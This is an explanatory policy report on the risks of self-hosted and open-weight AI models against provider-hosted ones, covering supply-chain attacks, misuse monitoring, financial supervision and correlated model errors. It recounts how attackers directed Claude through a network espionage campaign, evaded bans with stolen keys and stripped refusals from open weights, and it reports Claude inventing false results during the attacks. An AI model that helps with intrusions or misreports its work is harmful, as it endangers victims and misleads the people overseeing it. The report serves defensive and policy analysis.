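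Strangers can then use the model for free while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of these computers advertised that their models could call tools, for example to run code or control other software, so strangers may be able to do more harm on them. If the model can also search the owner's documents, a stranger may be able to ask it for a project plan or a password without breaking into anything.

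The total overstates how many computers were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the computers only once, while about 23,000 appeared regularly and produced roughly three-quarters of all observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the scans may have counted some computers more than once. The researchers also didn't estimate how many Ollama users keep their computers closed to the internet, so we can't tell from the study how common the mistake is.

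Even so, 23,000 is a lot of computers, and a provider's customers can't make this error. They can leak an access key, but the provider can cancel it. Nobody has that control over a stranger's home computer, and SentinelLABS could not tell what kind of network nearly a fifth of the computers were on.

About a third of these computers belonged to the largest cloud companies, so they weren't independent of the big clouds either. Of these computers in the United States, 18% were in Virginia, probably because it has many cloud data centres. Some people running their own models may therefore have depended on the region that failed in October 2025.

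### How owners can protect themselves, and the cost

Supporters of self-hosting can fairly reply that careful owners avoid most of these problems. An owner can install exact versions from a fixed list and compare each download with its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. PyPI recommends both steps. LiteLLM's Docker users were safe because their copy used such a list.

An owner can also wait before installing anything new. PyPI suggests a "cooldown" of, for example, three days. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the tampered LiteLLM and telnyx versions, which were available for less than four hours. It would also have avoided the CrowdStrike file if customers had been able to delay it.

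However, waiting also delays fixes for security flaws that attackers may already be using. PyPI therefore advises owners to scan for known flaws and let urgent fixes skip the delay. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Researchers scan new packages on PyPI, but the LiteLLM attack came to light because it crashed a computer that had installed the new version. If everyone had waited three days, the discovery might have taken longer.

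Isolating a machine from the internet would have blocked both failures, because the CrowdStrike file could not have reached it and the LiteLLM code could not have sent any keys out. A gateway can't be fully isolated because it has to contact AI providers, but a firewall can limit it to their addresses. A fully isolated machine is more work, since someone has to bring in every update by hand, including urgent ones.

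For the 50-person firm in the Kimi K3 example, the cost is mostly staff time. The table uses a labour rate of $60 an hour and rough guesses for the number of hours.

| Protection | Would it have helped? | Hours in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying updates on one machine first | CrowdStrike: yes, but customers could not do this in 2024. LiteLLM: only if the test revealed the theft | 104 | $6,240 |
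| Fixed versions and checksums | CrowdStrike: no. LiteLLM: yes | 68 | $4,080 |
| Restricted network | CrowdStrike: only if it blocked the updates. LiteLLM: yes, by stopping the theft | 76 | $4,560 |

Together these cost about $15,000, a fifth of what the firm would pay a host to run K3 for a year. A firm that already employs someone to look after its server can probably fit in the 248 hours. A firm that runs a small model on a spare computer that nobody manages will probably let everything update automatically. If it can afford only one of these protections, it has good reason to choose fixed versions with checksums, which are the cheapest and would have stopped the LiteLLM attack.

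The table leaves out hardware for testing. To try a new driver under realistic conditions, the firm would need a second $500,000 server. It could test on a cheaper computer with a smaller model, but would miss faults that appear only when eight chips work together.

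## What misuse controls are lost: the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into computer networks. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, closed the group's accounts and warned affected organisations. Anthropic could do this because every request went through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have seen the requests or been able to stop them. A hospital that hosts its own model is protected from a provider's decisions, but spies can download the same publicly released model.

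### What Anthropic saw and did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it reached. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

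The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. Anthropic also saw far more data going into Claude than text coming out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen files. It could see the group working on many targets at once, while each victim could see only its own network.

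Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that detect hacking and began building a system to catch such attacks earlier. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous volume of records.

These measures didn't affect most of the group's other tools, which were free security programs that Anthropic doesn't control. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to some networks on to other teams, and closing Claude accounts doesn't remove that access. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group moved to another model afterwards. It also gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't judge how quickly its monitoring caught the attackers.

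### What outside researchers questioned

The report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025), a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, said the indicators were the report's most important omission and noted that few of the attacks succeeded. One reason may be that Claude sometimes invented results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

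Other experts questioned how independently Claude had worked, as Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported. Some suspected that Anthropic's claims were marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

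The 80% to 90% figure is imprecise. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. People therefore accounted for about 4% of the time, much less than the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall. Neither number measures how far the attack would have got without their decisions.

This dispute matters more for forecasts of AI hacking than for the value of a provider's oversight. Even if Claude had done only half the work, Anthropic would still have had a record of it and could have closed the accounts. The missing indicators are a more serious weakness, because a provider's findings protect other people only if it shares them. Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists attackers' internet addresses and other traces for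 several cases.

### Which controls survive a download

A provider has six main ways to limit harmful use. The table shows what happens to each when the model is open-weight.

| Control | Closed model from a provider | Open-weight model from a host | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work most of the time | Work unless the host alters the model | Last until someone removes them |
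| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The host can run them | Only if the owner installs them |
| Monitoring | The provider sees all use of its service | The host sees use of its own service | Only the owner's own records |
| Account bans | The provider can ban any customer | The host can, but the customer can go to another host | Nobody can ban the owner |
| Later fixes | Reach every customer at once | Reach customers when the host installs them | Only if the owner installs them |
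| Withdrawal of the model | Stops all use | Stops use at that host | Impossible |

Refusals are the only misuse control built into a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The other controls need an intermediary between the user and the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but a criminal has no reason to turn it on.

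Bans are less effective than they look, even for closed models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and says these were only a subset of its bans in that period. But a banned attacker can come back with someone else's access key, and to the provider the traffic then appears to come from the key's owner. In spring 2026, one political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks.

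Later fixes are easier to overlook but may matter more. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the most dangerous behaviour, and the update applied to every user of Claude, including those with stolen keys. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but people misusing the model will keep the old one.

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest control. The US order of June 2026 cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 within hours, but no government could do the same to Kimi K3. This protects a self-hosting firm from a hasty order, but it would also protect criminals if a later test showed that K3 was much more dangerous than anyone had thought.

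### One firm's server and a public release

A hospital that runs a model in its own building is still subject to oversight. It can record which employee sent each request, and it answers to patients, regulators and insurers. Its managers may understand a suspicious request better than a provider could, because they know the employee's job. But the hospital can't see activity across many customers, as a provider can. If an intruder used its model to attack 30 other organisations, the hospital might see only unusual traffic at night. Owners who leave a server open to the internet, as thousands of people running Ollama have done, may not notice even the unusual traffic.

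Once a developer has published a model's weights, the hospital's decision to use them makes almost no difference to criminals, who can download the same file either way. Banning lawful firms from self-hosting would therefore deprive them of the benefits without reducing misuse.

Demand could matter more, because developers need money to train the next model. Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Demand from many small customers adds up, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that some 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

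The 50-person firm in the Kimi K3 example would pay a host about $75,600 a year. Even if Z.ai received all of that, it would be only 0.07% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. A firm that downloads the weights for internal use often pays the developer nothing, so self-hosting funds future releases less directly than buying the same model from its developer. Wide use may still help the developer attract investors.

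### How well safeguards in open-weight models hold up

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they acted as a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. They removed the model's refusals without reducing its other abilities, then trained it further in biology and hacking. Most developers had tested only whether the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests.

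They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek open-weight model. It did worse than o3 at hacking and couldn't break into any of five simulated networks without hints.

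OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss added only a small risk, because rival open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology. They hadn't retrained those rivals in the same way, so their comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But they warned that a series of releases could each look harmless and still raise the overall risk a great deal. If every developer published a model only when it scored no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills, ten successive releases could still raise the top score by 30 points.

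Hacking ability has risen this way since then. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete all 32 steps of their simulated attack on a company network, though it did so in only one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already managed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. But if each attempt had a one in ten chance, an attacker who tried ten such networks would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

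The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, although K3 solved none of the company's hardest challenges.

In government tests, the safeguards in these models were patchy even before anyone tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. When no malicious purpose was stated, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests.

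Developers can't solve this just by training models to refuse more often. Security staff build attacks on known flaws to test their own defences, so a model that always refused to help with such attacks would be less useful to them. An attacker who downloaded the model could also remove the refusals.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI and EleutherAI, an open research group, tested the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. They removed certain biology texts before training. Their strictest filter searched for words associated with biological threats and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI model for review. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

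The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on all the documents and some on the filtered set. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in other subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. These models still did poorly after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

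This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive a download, but the researchers list serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood every combination of attacks. They also accept that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, and expect the harder part to be finding good material to train on. The dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, which would deter most criminals but not a government.

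The experiment was also small. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, while K3 has about 400 times as many, and none was competitive with other models of the same size. OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a larger model, gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training data, but found no substantial effect on its biology scores. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the remaining half may be more than enough to learn from.

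Filtering training data would probably have done little to prevent the 2025 espionage campaign. Murray points out that many of the tasks in a break-in resemble ordinary programming, which is what Claude Code is for. A developer could leave out papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good coding assistant, but could hardly do so without the information about networks and passwords that an intruder needs.

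### Documented misuse of closed and open models

Keeping models closed hasn't stopped criminals from using them. Anthropic reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, every kind of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals working alone, adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A criminal broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

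Anthropic found only one case of malicious use of Fable or Mythos in this period, which was distillation. It credits the models' stronger safeguards with limiting what hackers can do with them. That may be right, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days, so attackers had much less time to misuse it.

There seems to be no comparable record for open-weight models, because no company can see how people use downloaded copies. Wallace and colleagues note that versions of many open models with their refusals removed are publicly available. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, contrasts open models with closed ones, whose developers can see who is using them and for what, in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about terrorist misuse of AI. A tally of known cases would therefore make closed models look more dangerous than they are, because their providers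 are able to publish cases.

In 2026 many attackers evidently thought a better model was worth the risk that its provider would notice them. Open-weight models are free to download, yet attackers still went to the trouble of stealing keys to use Claude, and one gang offered supposedly cheap Claude access as bait to steal its customers' passwords. Attackers may change their minds as open-weight models improve. Open-weight models lagged at hacking by four to seven months in AISI's tests, and AISI describes that lag as time for defenders to prepare.

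### Amodei's proposal

In July 2026, while officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese models, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to carry out attacks are not legitimate American businesses.

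Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He wants to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

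The same test could still lead to different decisions about a hosted model and a downloadable one. Suppose it shows that a model would be a real help to someone attacking hospitals. A provider might be allowed to sell access to that model with filters, monitoring and account bans, but a developer who published the weights would lose those controls. If regulators judged each model in the form it was released, they would approve the service and refuse the download. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could therefore work much like a ban on open weights, although it would be based on evidence about each model, not a general rule.

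Testing also needs someone who can stop a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but neither could have stopped a Chinese company from releasing them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them. It seems less likely for hacking tools, which governments use themselves.

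Anthropic would gain commercially if rivals found it harder to publish their models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But Amodei's proposal also covers Anthropic's own models, and the company doesn't seem to urgently need protection from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for Claude.

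### Do defenders need the same tools?

The July industry letter, which Microsoft signed and published on its website, argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic agrees that AI is valuable for defence, and wrote in its 2025 report that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for protecting networks. The letter and Anthropic differ on whether everyone should get those abilities at the same time.

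Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Hacking is different because a company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it. Broad access is therefore easier to justify for security work than for virology, as long as organisations install the repairs.

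A provider can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. This works well for those organisations, but others can be left waiting. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for access. If open-weight models are only four months behind, a delay like that uses up most of the time defenders have to prepare. The June order also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, which could not have happened with a downloaded model.

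Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety inside the company either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, the model download site, and models it was testing internally for hacking ability. No open weights were involved, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against restricting advanced models to a few companies. The firm also notes that Anthropic sells to the US government, and concludes that Anthropic's warning is really about the wrong state having powerful AI. It says this may be sound American policy but isn't an argument about safety.

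### Oversight as private power

The monitoring that exposed the spies also gives a provider a detailed view of its other users. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic stated where two hackers were studying, where one had done an internship and which company was interviewing him. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also included snippets of the prompts and code that attackers had used. A provider could learn as much from similar records about a journalist's sources or a law firm's clients.

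Monitoring also affects many innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. If its software flags 95% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 950 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Investigators would have to look through the conversations of more than ten innocent customers for each attacker they found. These figures are invented, but any system that looks for a few attackers among millions of users will have this problem.

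The provider also decides what counts as misuse. A customer cannot appeal to a court before losing an account, and the rules can change with the company's leadership or under government pressure. Security researchers are especially at risk of losing access, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but also lists private hosting as a benefit, since no data goes back to the model's developer.

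These are good reasons for an organisation with confidential records and its own security staff to self-host, and society loses little oversight when it does. The case for publishing the weights of a very capable hacking model is much weaker, because people whom nobody supervises could also run it privately.

A customer can sometimes have privacy without the provider releasing the model publicly. Anthropic could neither monitor nor turn off the Pentagon's copy of Claude, for example, but it knew who had it. A provider could offer hospitals or banks the same arrangement and require them by contract to keep their own logs and investigate misuse. But it would have to trust them not to leak the weights, and a small firm would probably find it hard to get such terms.

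## Financial supervision of shared AI providers

Few banks can do without large technology suppliers, so governments have started to supervise those suppliers. Since July 2026 the Bank of England and two other British regulators have overseen services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell to financial firms. The EU has a similar system, and regulators in both places expect banks to prepare for losing a supplier. These rules deal mainly with outages and do much less about a model that stays online but gives wrong answers to every bank that uses it.

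### How the rules work

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which puts it under the regulators' direct supervision. Under *Critical third parties*, a chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can do this only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential work depends on those services and how many financial firms use them, and it must let the supplier respond before it decides. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes this process as more flexible than the EU's.

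The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England then supervise the company together. They can make it test how it would cope with severe failures, report incidents in stages, assess its own resilience and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The company must send its incident reports to the affected banks as well as to the regulators. These powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system.

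The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. Each bank must list its important services and set an "impact tolerance", the longest disruption it could accept, for each one. It must then show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. For example, the outage of Claude on 3 September 2026 lasted just under three hours. If a bank used Claude to check payments for fraud, it could have waited for service to return if its tolerance was four hours, but would have needed another way to check payments if its tolerance was two.

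The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major. The most important firms must also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. Firms must have a sufficiently tested exit plan for services that support critical work.

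DORA also lets EU authorities inspect critical suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. Such an order against a cloud company that hundreds of banks rely on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent, so the threat is not very credible.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
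| Who designates suppliers | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities |
| Main test | Whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | How far a failure would disrupt finance, and how hard the supplier is to replace |
| Powers over the supplier | Make and enforce rules | Inspect, recommend changes, and fine it for refusing to cooperate |
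| Companies designated | 9 by November 2026 | 19 by July 2026 |
| Specialised AI developers | None | None on the first list, from November 2025 |

### No AI developer on the lists

The first four British designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Five more followed in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Many investors use BlackRock's Aladdin software to manage their portfolios, Bloomberg supplies data, and the other three supply payment and other financial technology. The government expects the total to remain small, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The EU has designated 19 providers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial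 system* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the British list, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. HM Treasury's announcement doesn't say whether the supervised services include these models. If they do, the regulators can ask Amazon how it keeps Claude running, but they have no such power over Anthropic, which trains it. The regime doesn't benefit a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

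In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI, and that it was gathering evidence for its first designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, complained to Computer Weekly that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". When the Treasury designated cloud providers, the committee welcomed the decision but said the government might need to add specific AI firms later, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

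The case for supervising AI providers depends on how much important work runs on their models. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, those that matter most to the firm, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many suppliers share the work, and "AI" also includes older techniques such as fraud scoring. In the regulators' 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, made up only about a sixth of AI uses, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*.

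This part of the regime probably wouldn't cover models that banks host themselves, because the Treasury can designate only companies that provide services to financial firms. If twenty banks downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it themselves, Moonshot would arguably not be providing a service to any of them, however much they depended on its model.

### What officials fear and what has happened

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, assessed AI in April 2025. It warned that many firms might rely on a few suppliers and be unable to switch quickly if one failed. It also described a future in which widely used models share a weakness, leading many banks to underestimate the same risk and charge too little interest on loans exposed to it.

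The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body with a similar job, reached much the same view later that year. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues list features of AI that could amplify existing dangers in finance. These features include supplier concentration, uniform models, the speed at which they act and users' excessive trust in them.

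There is good evidence that financial firms depend on outside suppliers. The Amazon failure of October 2025, for example, disrupted several British banks on the same day. The evidence for AI models is weaker. Their outages are frequent, but there seems to be no documented case of one causing serious trouble across many banks, or of many lenders losing money because a shared language model misjudged the same risk.

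The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Banks have only recently begun using these models for important decisions, and a bad loan can take years to default. When losses appear, a bank may blame the economy or its own staff and never compare its decisions with those of other banks that use the same model.

### Models that are wrong for everyone at once

A bank's controls usually detect when a service stops. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. In its example, a lender moves into a new group of customers unlike those its credit model was trained on. The model scores every application promptly, so the lender never breaches an impact tolerance measured in hours, but more and more of the scores are wrong. To notice, the lender would have to track whether its applicants are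 changing and whether borrowers repay as often as the model predicted.

At one lender this is an ordinary business problem. If many lenders use the same model, their mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose that *n* lenders of equal size each lose money through AI mistakes, that these losses vary from year to year with standard deviation *σ*, and that any two lenders' losses have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

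*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The table gives the result as a percentage of *σ*.

| Correlation between lenders | 1 lender | 100 lenders | 10,000 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If lenders' mistakes are independent, a bad year at one lender barely affects the total, but with a correlation of just 0.3, more than half of the variation remains no matter how many lenders there are. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar minimum for the worst losses from AI agents that share a model. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this minimum, and that only limiting dependence on any one model beforehand can lower it. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

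If this argument is right, much of what supervisors now do would not help with shared mistakes. But its numbers are illustrative, and it is about harm that nobody can reverse and that no review catches in time. That fits an agent sending money to a criminal better than it fits lending, where a bank that notices unusual defaults in March can change its rules in April and limit the damage.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

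Buying from a different vendor may not solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options in a four-option question would agree 33% of the time.

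Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A bank that replaces one leading model with another, or uses a second model to check the first, may therefore remain exposed to many of the same errors.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that one model errs when another does. A yes-or-no loan decision has only one wrong answer, so what matters is how often two models fail on the same applicant. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model in the same way, all three will reject one in ten.

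Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the agreement. If a test's official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake. The best models make few real errors, so faulty questions would make up a larger share of the errors counted against them. This could exaggerate the correlation among the models that banks are most likely to buy. Faulty keys probably don't explain all of the agreement, since developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on answers from each other's models.

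Self-hosting doesn't change what a model has learned. Twenty banks running identical copies of K3 would be safe from an outage at Moonshot, but given the same loan application and instructions, their copies would tend to make the same mistake. Banks could make shared mistakes less likely by retraining their copies on their own loan records, which is easier with open weights. They could also keep an older statistical scorecard and have a person review cases where its result differs from the AI's.

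Supervisors could directly measure how much lenders' AI systems overlap in their failures by giving every large lender the same few thousand invented loan applications and counting how often the systems fail on the same ones. They would learn more from this test than from a list of vendors, because banks may use the same model differently, and products from different vendors may be built on the same model.

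### Why insurers limit their cover

The same reasoning applies to insurers, which stay solvent by covering many clients who rarely claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $100,000. Expected claims are $10 million a year, or $1,000 per client. If the failures are independent, about 100 clients claim each year, rarely more than 130, and a reserve of $15 million on top of premiums is ample.

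If all 10,000 clients rely on one provider with a 1% chance of failing badly, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If investors want a return of 8% a year for putting up that $1 billion, that adds $80 million to the annual cost. Each client would then pay about $9,000 a year for cover against an expected loss of $1,000. With independent failures, the same calculation gives about $1,120.

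*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds no publicly advertised product that covers a provider failure affecting many insurers' clients. The paper argues that such a failure is random enough to insure, but that the losses aren't independent, the total has no clear upper limit, and clients wouldn't pay a premium that reflected this. A hurricane also causes many claims at once, but it hits one region and its strength can be measured. A faulty model can affect clients on every continent, and its severity has no standard measure like wind speed.

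Insurers can limit their exposure by excluding failures at a client's AI provider, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, or by capping what they pay for any one event. If the insurer above capped its total payment for one provider's failure at $50 million, each client would get $5,000 towards a $100,000 loss. Munich Re sells guarantees of a model's performance with a limit on each one, and requires regular reports that could reveal a growing cluster of failures.

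Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and say it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, although nobody has priced it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, and some have written broader ones. A client may learn only after a loss whether its policy applies. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so gains if clients buy separate cover, but it is still unclear what many existing policies cover.

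Larger pools of money could absorb some of the risk. With a catastrophe bond, for example, investors lose their money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues think such bonds haven't appeared because nobody has agreed on which event should trigger the loss. A six-hour outage might cost clients almost nothing, while a model that stayed online but gave subtly wrong answers for a month could cost them a great deal. Governments could also promise to cover the worst losses, as the United States does for terrorism, but Leung and colleagues expect that to come last, because no AI failure has yet been bad enough to make governments act.

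Insurers are also starting to use the same models. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) expects language models to help insurers estimate what claims will cost, but warns that reusing the same models makes insurers depend on shared predictions. A flaw in a popular model could then both cause claims from clients and lead insurers to set aside too little money to pay them.

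### Objections to relying on supervision

British regulators see only part of the companies they supervise. They deal mostly with European subsidiaries, but the Amazon failure of October 2025 began in Virginia. Much of the relevant knowledge about AI is even harder for them to get. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that a bank may not know about a model's risks because the developer keeps them confidential or hasn't noticed them, or because they arise only when several companies' products work together. They want regulation to cover developers as well as banks. Microsoft, which funded their research, is a designated cloud company and also sells AI.

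An inspector with full access can check a provider's backup power and its procedure for releasing updates, but can't read a model's weights well enough to predict its mistakes. Full access also wouldn't have let British regulators stop the US government from withdrawing Fable 5.

Designation could also entrench the largest companies, because banks may treat it as a seal of approval. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told Parliament that designation implies no judgement on a service's "quality, security or reliability", according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A cautious purchasing department may still find it easier to justify choosing a supervised supplier. However, only designated companies have to pay the costs of supervision.

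Regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If each designated company paid an equal share, Form3, a smaller supplier, would pay as much as Amazon. A fee based on size would charge smaller companies less and give a growing AI developer less reason to resist designation.

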